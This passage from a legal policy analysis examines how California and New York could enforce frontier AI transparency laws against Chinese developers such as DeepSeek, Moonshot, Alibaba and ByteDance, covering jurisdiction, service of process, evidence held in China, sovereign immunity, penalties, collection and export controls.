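The wins against TikTok are weaker evidence that a state court can exercise jurisdiction over a parent in Beijing. The Iowa court treated all five defendants together because none had asked for separate treatment. In Indiana, ByteDance and two related companies avoided jurisdiction. Judge Mathias (2024), in *State of Indiana v. TikTok Inc*, explained that the state's arguments on appeal concerned only the contacts of TikTok Inc., a California company that had reported more than $46 million of Indiana income for 2021.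 The court also cited the presumption that a subsidiary's contacts do not count as its parent's. Indiana's supreme court declined to take the case, though two justices voted to hear it (WFYI, 2025).

Other courts have agreed that states can sue TikTok itself. A Kentucky judge relied on how the company had designed and marketed the app for residents, according to Maynard's *Judge clears way for AG's lawsuit against TikTok to proceed* (2026). A Minnesota court rejected every ground TikTok raised for dismissal, according to the Minnesota Attorney General's *Attorney General Ellison defeats motion to dismiss in lawsuit against TikTok* (2026). A Nebraska judge had also found jurisdiction in January 2025, according to the Nebraska Attorney General (2025). New York's suit survived a motion to dismiss in May 2025 (Data Privacy and Security Insider, 2025).

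In June 2024, the Arkansas Attorney General (2024) sued PDD Holdings and WhaleCo, the American company that runs the Temu app. Nebraska and Kentucky sued the same two companies in 2025. Arizona sued that December, and Temu denied the allegations, according to Fortune (2025). Oklahoma sued in May 2026 and Iowa in July.

These state suits do not yet seem to have produced a leading decision on whether a state court has jurisdiction over PDD. In January 2026, in a private suit by the fashion retailer Shein, a federal judge dismissed PDD for lack of jurisdiction but kept WhaleCo in the case, according to Bloomberg Law's *Temu Narrows Shein’s IP-Theft Suit as Parent Dismissed* (2026).

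Texas's settlement with Temu requires the company to pay $3 million and, within 180 days, move Texans' data to US servers owned by an American company, according to Rijo (2026) in *Temu faces $8m per failed audit under Texas data settlement*. WBAP's *Texas Forces Temu To Rewrite Data, Product Safety Rules* (2026) adds that the terms include annual audits of the app and its products. Unlike many AI developers, Temu had a large American business to protect.

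No state appears to have sued DeepSeek as of early December 2026. Texas Attorney General Ken Paxton opened an investigation on 14 February 2025 and told the company that it had violated state law, according to his office's *Attorney General Ken Paxton Announces Investigation into DeepSeek* (2025). The investigation concerns data privacy, not frontier AI duties. The Record's *Texas investigating DeepSeek for violating data privacy law* reports that Paxton also asked Google and Apple for their analysis of the DeepSeek app and any documents the company had submitted to their app stores. A state can get useful information this way, but an app store is unlikely to know how many tokens a developer used for training.

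### Delivering the papers in China

A court cannot normally proceed until the plaintiff formally delivers the complaint to the defendant, a step called service. China and the United States both belong to the Hague Service Convention, a treaty that governs service abroad in civil and commercial cases. The attorney general would translate the documents into Chinese and send them to China's Ministry of Justice, which passes them to a local court for delivery. This often takes six months to a year, sometimes longer.

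The Hague Service Convention lets a country object to service by mail, and China has done so, so mailing the complaint to a developer in Hangzhou would not be valid service. In *Honda Motor Co. v. Superior Court* (1992), a California appeals court held that improper service in Japan was invalid even though Honda had received the papers.

The ministry can also refuse a request it considers harmful to China's sovereignty or security. It did so when Missouri sued China and several Chinese institutions over the COVID-19 pandemic. A suit against a private developer is less provocative, but the ministry might object that a state seeking a penalty is exercising public power, so the case is not "civil or commercial." If the ministry does not respond, the treaty allows a court to enter judgment after six months, provided the plaintiff has made every reasonable effort to get confirmation of service.

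Some judges let plaintiffs serve Chinese companies by email. They reason that the treaty does not mention email and that China objected only to service by post. Others, including a federal judge in Manhattan in *Smart Study v. Acuteye-US* (2022), hold that the treaty allows only the methods it lists. The second view fits the treaty better, since a country that refuses service by post would presumably object to email too. Many of the rulings that allowed email also involved online sellers who hid their addresses, which is not a problem with a company as well known as DeepSeek. An attorney general who served a developer by email would risk having the judgment set aside later.

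A plaintiff may be able to avoid the Hague Service Convention by serving a developer's American subsidiary, because the treaty applies only when documents have to be sent abroad. In *Volkswagenwerk v. Schlunk* (1988), the Supreme Court allowed a plaintiff to serve a German carmaker through its American subsidiary because Illinois law treated the subsidiary as the parent's agent. A California appeals court reached a similar result in a 2009 case against Yamaha. New York courts generally require the parent to control the subsidiary more closely. Serving a subsidiary could save months in a case against ByteDance or Alibaba, which have American subsidiaries, but DeepSeek and Moonshot have no known US company to serve.

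States could avoid most of these problems by requiring each large developer to name an agent in the United States who can accept legal papers. The European Union similarly requires many foreign developers of general-purpose models to appoint a representative in the EU. A developer could also agree in advance to receive legal papers by a faster method. In *Rockefeller Technology Investments v. Changzhou SinoType* (2020), California's Supreme Court held a Chinese company to a contract in which it had agreed to receive notice by courier. New York could include similar consent in its registration form, but that consent would not bind a developer that never registered.

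### Evidence held in China

To prove that a model near the compute threshold crossed it, the state would need the developer's training records, which are probably in China.

Article 36 of China's Data Security Law forbids organisations and individuals in China to give data stored there to a foreign court or law enforcement agency without official approval. The authorities can fine a company that breaks the rule up to 5 million yuan (about $700,000) in serious cases, and can suspend its business or revoke its licence. For most developers, losing a licence at home would be far worse than a fine in California. The law probably does not prevent a developer from publishing a transparency report, since the report goes to the public and not to a court.

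China's Civil Procedure Law also bars foreigners from collecting evidence in the country without permission, so an American lawyer cannot simply question an engineer in Beijing, even one willing to talk. The official channel is the Hague Evidence Convention, under which the court sends a request to China's Ministry of Justice. China will consider requests for documents only if they clearly list the documents and show a direct connection with the case. A request for the token count and chip-hours of a named model would have a better chance than one for "all records about training", which would fail. Even the narrower request could take a long time, and the ministry might refuse it.

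American courts do not have to use the treaty. In *Aérospatiale* (1987), the Supreme Court held that a judge may order a foreign party to produce documents under ordinary American rules, even if foreign law forbids it. The judge should consider how important the documents are, where they originated, how specific the request is, whether the information is available another way, and each country's interests. The documents' origin would favour the developer, but their importance would strongly favour the state, particularly if it asked for only a few figures. In *Cadence v. Syntronic* (2022), a federal judge in California ordered a Chinese company to send computers to the United States for inspection despite its objections under China's personal data law.

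If the developer still refused to produce the evidence, a New York or California judge could penalize it by treating the disputed fact as proved. This penalty may be the state's best response to the Data Security Law, because the attorney general could establish training compute without seeing the training logs.

The Supreme Court limited this penalty in *Societe Internationale v. Rogers* (1958), holding that a court should not dismiss a company's whole case when foreign secrecy law had prevented disclosure and the company had tried in good faith to comply. A Chinese developer that had applied to the ministry for approval and been refused could make the same argument. The judge might then draw only a cautious inference from the missing records.

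Such an inference would be reasonable for a model like the one ByteDance is reportedly training, since outside estimates already put it near the threshold. It would be hard to justify for DeepSeek V4 Pro, which probably used about a tenth of the threshold compute. A state would be wise to have its own compute estimate before suing. American staff who worked on the model could also testify, so any San Jose researchers would be especially useful in a case against ByteDance.

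### If the developer belongs to the state

Private companies such as DeepSeek and Moonshot have no sovereign immunity, even if state funds hold small stakes in them. A state-owned developer might have immunity under the Foreign Sovereign Immunities Act, the federal law that governs when American courts can hear claims against foreign governments and their companies.

The act protects a company if a foreign government owns a majority of its shares. Under *Dole Food v. Patrickson* (2003), the government must own those shares directly, so a subsidiary of a state-owned company does not qualify on the basis of ownership. That would probably exclude the listed company China Telecom, whose majority owner is a state-owned group. A government research institute could instead claim to be an "organ" of the state, a status that depends more on its functions and on how closely officials control it.

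Immunity would not end the case if the developer sold its model to Americans, because the act has an exception for commercial activity. In *Republic of Argentina v. Weltover* (1992), the Supreme Court explained that an activity is commercial if private companies do the same kind of thing, whatever the government's purpose. Selling access to a chatbot clearly qualifies. It is much less clear whether the exception would cover a model that a government institute used only for its own research in China. A developer covered by the act could move the lawsuit to federal court, where a judge would decide it without a jury.

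The exception can apply to some claims in a lawsuit and not others, as it did in Missouri's pandemic suit against China. In 2024 a federal appeals court held that immunity barred most of the state's claims, but it allowed one about hoarding protective equipment because buying and selling such goods is commercial. China did not take part, and in March 2025 a judge ordered the defendants to pay about $24 billion.

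### Judgment with or without the developer

A developer that wants to keep its American customers would probably appear in court and contest jurisdiction first, which can take years. Indiana sued TikTok in December 2022, and the dispute over jurisdiction lasted until June 2025, even though TikTok had an American company that was easy to reach. On a similar timetable, the developer could release two or three new models before the parties exchanged any evidence about the model in dispute.

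A developer with no American business might ignore the lawsuit, and the state could then ask for a default judgment. In California, a defendant that fails to respond generally admits the facts alleged in the complaint, which would include the amount of training compute. New York requires some proof of the facts, but the developer would not be there to challenge the state's estimate of the compute.

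A developer's failure to appear does not give the court jurisdiction or fix faulty service. The developer could ignore the suit, wait for the state to try to collect, and then argue that the judgment was void. An attorney general would therefore have good reason to serve the developer through the slow official route and to sue one with paying customers in the state.

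## Collecting penalties and other forms of pressure

California or New York could probably collect a penalty from Alibaba or ByteDance, which have companies and property in the United States. Either state would struggle to collect from DeepSeek or Moonshot, except by intercepting money that American customers owe them. The penalties are small for companies of this size, and neither law expressly lets a state take a model off the market. The risk of losing American customers is probably a stronger reason for a Chinese developer to comply.

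### What a violation costs

California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. New York's can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. In both states the amount depends on the severity of the violation. Both states penalize a company for not publishing or sending a required document, making a false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk, not reporting an incident, or not following its own framework.

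A large Chinese developer that offered one frontier model in both states and published neither a framework nor a transparency report would commit two violations in each state. California could seek $2 million. New York could seek $4 million, if a second violation in the same lawsuit counts as "subsequent", and another $365,000 if the developer went a year without a disclosure filing. The total of about $6.4 million would be 1.3% of annual revenue for a company just over the $500 million threshold and about 0.005% for Alibaba.

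A longer delay might not increase the penalty much. New York counts each day that a company fails to file its disclosure statement, but neither law counts days for the other documents, so a court could well treat a framework that is three years late as one violation. The developer might also owe nothing extra for failing to send summaries of its internal risk assessments, because that duty covers "any assessment" and a company that makes none has nothing to summarise.

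Both penalty clauses apply only to large frontier developers. A company with $450 million in revenue that trains a frontier model must publish a transparency report and report incidents, but neither clause penalizes it for failing to do so. Moonshot or MiniMax could be in that position in 2027. California's protection for safety staff can also be enforced against smaller developers. Under the text of SB 53 from AGORA, an employee of any frontier developer can sue over retaliation, ask for a court order and recover legal fees.

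### New York's disclosure filing

The disclosure statement that large frontier developers must file in New York has to include, according to the text from the New York State Senate:

- the developer's name and every name under which it does business;
- its main address and any offices in New York;
- its significant owners and, for a private company, anyone who held 5% or more in the previous five years;
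- three contacts who will answer the state's questions about the act.

The developer must renew the statement every two years, or sooner if the model changes owners or the information changes materially. Named contacts would help the office deal with a company whose staff are all in China. But the contacts' job is to receive inquiries, and the act does not make them agents who can accept service of a lawsuit.

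Large developers also share the office's operating costs "pro rata", though the act gives no formula. If the office cost $10 million a year and ten companies paid equal shares, each would owe $1 million, nearly three times the total of a full year's daily penalties. A company that doesn't register still owes its share on paper, because the office can demand it as well as the penalty. But if Chinese developers ignored the bills, the registered companies might have to cover the shortfall, which would be a modest example of the unequal burden that critics of state AI laws complain about.

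The office will publish a list of the developers that have filed, leaving out the details of their contact people. A bank or hospital choosing a model could check the list and ask a developer that isn't on it why it is missing.

### Whether a state could block a model

New York comes closest to being able to block a model. Its act forbids large frontier developers from operating one in the state without a current filing, but provides only financial penalties for breaking that rule. Both states would have to rely on older, general laws to obtain a court order, and both frontier laws preserve remedies under existing law.

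**California's Unfair Competition Law** prohibits "unlawful" business practices, so the attorney general can base a claim on a violation of almost any other law. A court can order the company to stop, make it return money to customers, and impose a penalty of up to $2,500 per violation. Because the law has no revenue threshold, California could try to use it against a smaller frontier developer that never published a transparency report.

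The developer would object that legislators chose to penalize only large companies. In *Cel-Tech v. Los Angeles Cellular* (1999), the California Supreme Court held that a plaintiff cannot use the Unfair Competition Law where another law permits the conduct or bars the claim. SB 53 does neither. It requires smaller developers to publish the report, and its rule that only the attorney general can sue applies only to its own penalty. The state has the better argument for a court order, but its case for penalties is weaker because they would undo a distinction legislators made deliberately.

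These penalties can be very large when a court counts many violations. In *People v. Johnson & Johnson* (2022), a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties for misleading marketing of pelvic mesh, based on hundreds of thousands of separate communications. A missing report is a single omission, so a court would be less likely to count each user as a violation.

**New York's Executive Law 63(12)** lets the attorney general seek a court order against "repeated" or "persistent" illegal conduct in business. Conduct that affects more than one person can count as repeated. A large developer that kept offering an unregistered frontier model to New Yorkers would probably meet that standard. The court could also order restitution or damages, but the section sets no fixed penalty.

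A court in either state would probably order the developer to publish the missing documents before it considered making the developer withdraw the model, because the purpose of both laws is disclosure. If the developer ignored the order, a judge could hold it in contempt, but that would have little effect on a company with no people or property in the United States.

The state would then have to turn to American companies. Courts can enforce an order against anyone who knowingly helps a defendant break it. Amazon, which shares revenue from Kimi K3 with Moonshot, would be more exposed than a host that downloaded free weights and had no dealings with their developer. An app store or a repository such as Hugging Face would probably invoke Section 230, the federal law that protects online services from liability for other people's content. In *Hassell v. Bird* (2018), the California Supreme Court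 overturned an order that would have required Yelp, which was not a party to the case, to remove a reviewer's posts.

State legislators could try to ban Chinese models outright, but a federal judge blocked Montana's 2023 ban on TikTok before it took effect. He found that the ban probably violated the First Amendment and intruded on federal power over foreign affairs. In 2025 the US Supreme Court upheld a federal law that required ByteDance to sell TikTok or lose access to the American market, but Congress had based that law on national security. A state law would be more likely to survive in court if it suspended any unregistered frontier model, whatever its origin, than if it banned Chinese ones.

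### Finding something to seize

To collect a judgment, the state has to find property the developer owns and ask a court to seize it. The property could be equipment, a bank account, shares in another company or money that a customer owes the developer. The state normally can't take a subsidiary's property to pay its parent's debt, though it can try to seize the parent's shares in the subsidiary.

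ByteDance and Alibaba both have American subsidiaries. ByteDance also kept a stake of just under 20% in TikTok's American joint venture, and Alibaba has a cloud region in Silicon Valley. Alibaba's New York listing is of limited use for collecting a penalty, because the shares that trade there belong to investors rather than to the company.

DeepSeek and Moonshot have no known US company, so the best target would be money on its way to them. Amazon's usage-based payments for K3 are the clearest example. A court could order Amazon to pay the state instead, unless the money was owed to a separate company, such as a subsidiary in Singapore. Subscription payments would be harder to intercept because each is small and passes quickly through a payment company.

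The New York branch of a Chinese bank would not give the state access to accounts in China. In *Motorola Credit v. Standard Chartered Bank* (2014), New York's highest court confirmed that an order served on a bank's New York branch does not freeze accounts at its foreign branches.

Even property elsewhere in the United States might be out of reach, because under an old rule, courts do not enforce another government's penalties. The US Supreme Court explained in *Huntington v. Attrill* (1892) that the rule covers laws that punish a wrong to the public, not laws that compensate a private person. A civil penalty for a missing report looks much more like punishment than compensation. A Nevada court could therefore refuse to collect California's penalty, and courts in Singapore and Hong Kong, which follow a similar rule from English law, very probably would refuse.

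Either state can wait to collect, however. A California judgment lasts ten years and the state can renew it, while a New York judgment lasts twenty years. A developer that ignored a penalty in 2027 would still have to consider it before opening an American office in 2032.

### Missouri's judgment against China

*Missouri v PRC* (2025) shows that a $24 billion award can be worth very little. Missouri won the judgment against China and eight other Chinese defendants over the pandemic. The state's expert estimated that it would lose more than $8 billion in tax revenue between 2020 and 2051, and the judge tripled that amount under antitrust law.

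In November 2025 Missouri asked the US State Department to deliver the judgment to six of the nine defendants, a step required before any seizure. The Missouri Attorney General's Office said it would start with "Chinese-owned assets", including farmland.

Transnational Litigation Blog's *New Developments in U.S. Covid Litigation Against China* (2025) explains why this will probably fail. Missouri can take only property that the defendants own, not farmland owned by other Chinese investors. A foreign government's property is also immune unless the government used it for the commercial activity behind the claim. Here that activity was hoarding masks and gloves, and it is hard to think of any property in the United States that China used for it.

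Missouri had served the other three defendants by email, and the blog also suggests that the state may have left them out because it realised this was invalid.

Mississippi won a similar default judgment for more than $25 billion in November 2025. Most of it came from a penalty of $1,000 for each of 20.8 million items of protective equipment. The judge also ordered the defendants not to hoard such equipment again. A court can evidently impose a penalty and issue an order against defendants who never appear, though neither is necessarily effective.

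The Chinese side has since responded in both countries. Wuhan's city government and two research institutions sued Missouri for defamation in a Wuhan court in April 2025, seeking 356.44 billion yuan (about $53 billion). The court accepted the case in November 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese court hears COVID defamation case against US state of Missouri* (2026). In August 2026, the province of Hubei and the Chinese Academy of Sciences hired the American law firm White & Case and asked the federal court in Missouri to cancel the judgment. They argue that the court had no power to hear the case and that the judgment interferes with foreign affairs. Missouri replied that the challenge came too late, according to The Epoch Times' *湖北聘美律所挑战疫情赔偿判决 密苏里州回应* (2026). Missouri does not appear to have collected anything so far.

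Seizing property could also provoke retaliation. Transnational Litigation Blog's *China's Covid Countersuit* warns that if Missouri took Chinese government assets, China could remove protection from American government property in China, not just Missouri's.

Most of Missouri's difficulties come from having sued a government. A private developer lacks a government's immunity, so California could seize Alibaba's property in the state regardless of its use. The sums are also far smaller, and Alibaba would almost certainly pay $2 million rather than risk its American business. With DeepSeek, though, California would face Missouri's basic problem of finding property that the defendant owns.

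### Asking a Chinese court to enforce the judgment

Chinese courts recognised and enforced 972 foreign judgments in 2025, according to JTN (2026), a newsletter on dispute resolution in China. China and the United States have no treaty on enforcing each other's judgments, so Chinese courts rely on reciprocity, the principle that each country's courts should honour the other's judgments.

Two recent cases favoured American plaintiffs. A court in Wuxi enforced a $73 million judgment from a California state court, according to ip fray's *Chinese court enforces $73 million U.S. judgment* (2025). Shanghai's high court upheld recognition of a Delaware judgment for more than $44 million in securities fraud damages, in a case that took seven years. Han Kun Law Offices, which represented the winning side, calls it the first American judgment that a Chinese court has recognised on the basis of "legal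 reciprocity". That standard is met if American law would allow a court to enforce a comparable Chinese judgment.

A state's penalty would be much harder to enforce in China. American courts would not enforce a Chinese government fine, so there is no reciprocity for this kind of judgment. *Introductory Note to the Conference Summary of the Symposium* (Gan, 2022) introduces a translation of the Chinese Supreme People's Court's rules, which cover foreign judgments in "civil and commercial cases". A government's suit to penalize a developer for breaking a safety law probably doesn't count as one.

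The rules also require a Chinese court to refuse a judgment if the developer was not lawfully summoned, or if the judgment violates China's sovereignty, security or public interest. The court may refuse to enforce the part of an award that greatly exceeds the actual loss. A Guangzhou court did this when it recognised American judgments but not their punitive damages, according to Chambers' *Enforcement of Judgments 2025* (2025). A court might treat a penalty for a missing transparency report the same way, because the penalty compensates nobody for a loss.

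Before ruling on a case based on reciprocity, a Chinese court must also get approval from the Supreme People's Court. That court seems very unlikely to approve a penalty that an American state imposed on one of China's leading AI companies.

### Device bans, app stores and federal restrictions

Governments have tried several other ways to put pressure on DeepSeek, mostly because of privacy and security. The table compares their effects.

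| Measure | Example | Effect on DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on government devices | Texas and New York banned the app from state devices in early 2025 | Officials lost access; no known change in what the company publishes |
| App-store removal | South Korea suspended new downloads in February 2025 | The company revised its privacy policy, and downloads resumed in April |
| Procurement rule | The US defence policy law for 2026 tells the Pentagon to keep DeepSeek's models off its systems | It lost a customer that it was unlikely to win anyway |
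| General federal restriction | Members of Congress have proposed wider limits on Chinese AI | No nationwide ban; Americans can still use its app, API and weights |

South Korea's suspension is the most encouraging example for California and New York, because a regulator got DeepSeek to change a public document by restricting the company's access to users. Similarly, Italy's competition authority closed an investigation after DeepSeek committed to warn users more clearly about false answers. Both regulators wanted something specific that the company could do at little cost, much like publishing a transparency report.

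A state would need Apple's and Google's cooperation, or a court order, to remove an app from their stores. The website, the API and the weights would still be available. Removal would therefore put useful pressure on a developer that wants ordinary consumers, but not on one that sells mainly to software companies.

A device ban gives a developer no reason to comply with SB 53 or the RAISE Act, because publishing a framework would not lift the ban. A purchasing rule could provide a reason if the state bought only from developers that had published the required documents, and asked its contractors to build only on those developers' models. The rule should apply to models from every country, because one that singled out China might conflict with federal policy. In *Crosby v. National Foreign Trade Council* (2000), the Supreme Court struck down a Massachusetts law that penalized bidders for state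 contracts if they did business with Burma, because the law conflicted with federal sanctions.

The federal government has much stronger powers. In 2024 the Commerce Department banned the sale of antivirus software from the Russian company Kaspersky, which then left the American market. But federal measures do not always stop Americans from using a company's products. The department added Z.ai to its Entity List in January 2025, which restricts American exports to the company but does not bar Americans from using its models. Amazon added Z.ai's GLM 4.7 to Bedrock about a year later.

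### Voluntary compliance

Chinese developers have published some safety work, but little that resembles a frontier AI framework. The most detailed framework comes from the government-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory, which released it in July 2025 with Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy. It sets risk thresholds for dangers such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control. The laboratory has also published tests of leading models against those thresholds.

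The companies themselves have done less. DeepSeek's paper on R1, published in *Nature* in September 2025, included safety evaluations, and Moonshot reported cybersecurity tests for K3. Alibaba, DeepSeek and Tencent were among 17 Chinese companies that signed general safety commitments in December 2024. At the Seoul AI summit in May 2024, Z.ai, then called Zhipu, promised to publish a framework before the next summit in February 2025, but missed that deadline.

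No major Chinese developer appears to have published a framework covering all the subjects California requires, or to have cited SB 53 or the RAISE Act in its safety documents. Anthropic, by contrast, published a framework written for SB 53 shortly before the law took effect. Probably no Chinese model released so far has crossed the compute threshold, so the lack of Chinese frameworks is not evidence that developers are defying the laws.

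A Chinese developer that crossed the threshold would have good reasons to comply. The basic transparency report costs almost nothing. American business customers may ask for safety documents, and Moonshot would not want to explain an unpaid California penalty to investors in its Hong Kong listing. The European Union also requires safety documentation for the largest models and can fine their developers up to 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For Alibaba, 3% would be more than $4 billion. A company that wrote a framework for Europe could adapt it fairly cheaply for California and New York.

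A large developer also has a reason not to publish a framework. Once it does, each failure to follow the framework is a violation, and so is a misleading statement about compliance. A company that publishes nothing gives the state fewer claims to bring and less evidence. This matters little to Alibaba, because a state can easily penalize it for not publishing, but for a developer with no American assets, publishing is close to voluntary.

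### China's draft export controls

On 16 October 2026 China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft would cover deploying restricted models overseas but would not cover giving foreigners access to them through a website, app or API. China's commerce ministry said that most AI technology would remain freely exportable.

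A developer could therefore keep serving Californians from computers in China without an export licence. It might need one to run a restricted model in an American data centre, or to give a company such as Amazon a version that was not already public. If licences were hard to get, Chinese developers would have fewer servers and partners in the United States, which a state would need to collect a penalty. They would still have the paying customers who help give a state court jurisdiction over them.

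The draft exempts technology that is already public through open-source releases or papers, and simplifies licensing for open-source exports. The exemption should protect K3, whose weights are already online. It is less clear whether it would cover a new frontier model, because the weights are not public until the developer releases them. If the developer needed a licence first, the Chinese government could delay or stop the release.

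The controls could also affect what developers disclose. A basic transparency report contains nothing resembling restricted technology, but a large developer's framework has to describe how it tests its models and protects their weights. A cautious company might consult the ministry before publishing those details, or it might omit them, in which case it would need a ground for redaction other than Chinese law.

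The final list could differ from the draft. Until it takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026). The Chinese government may therefore learn about some overseas deployments before California or New York does.
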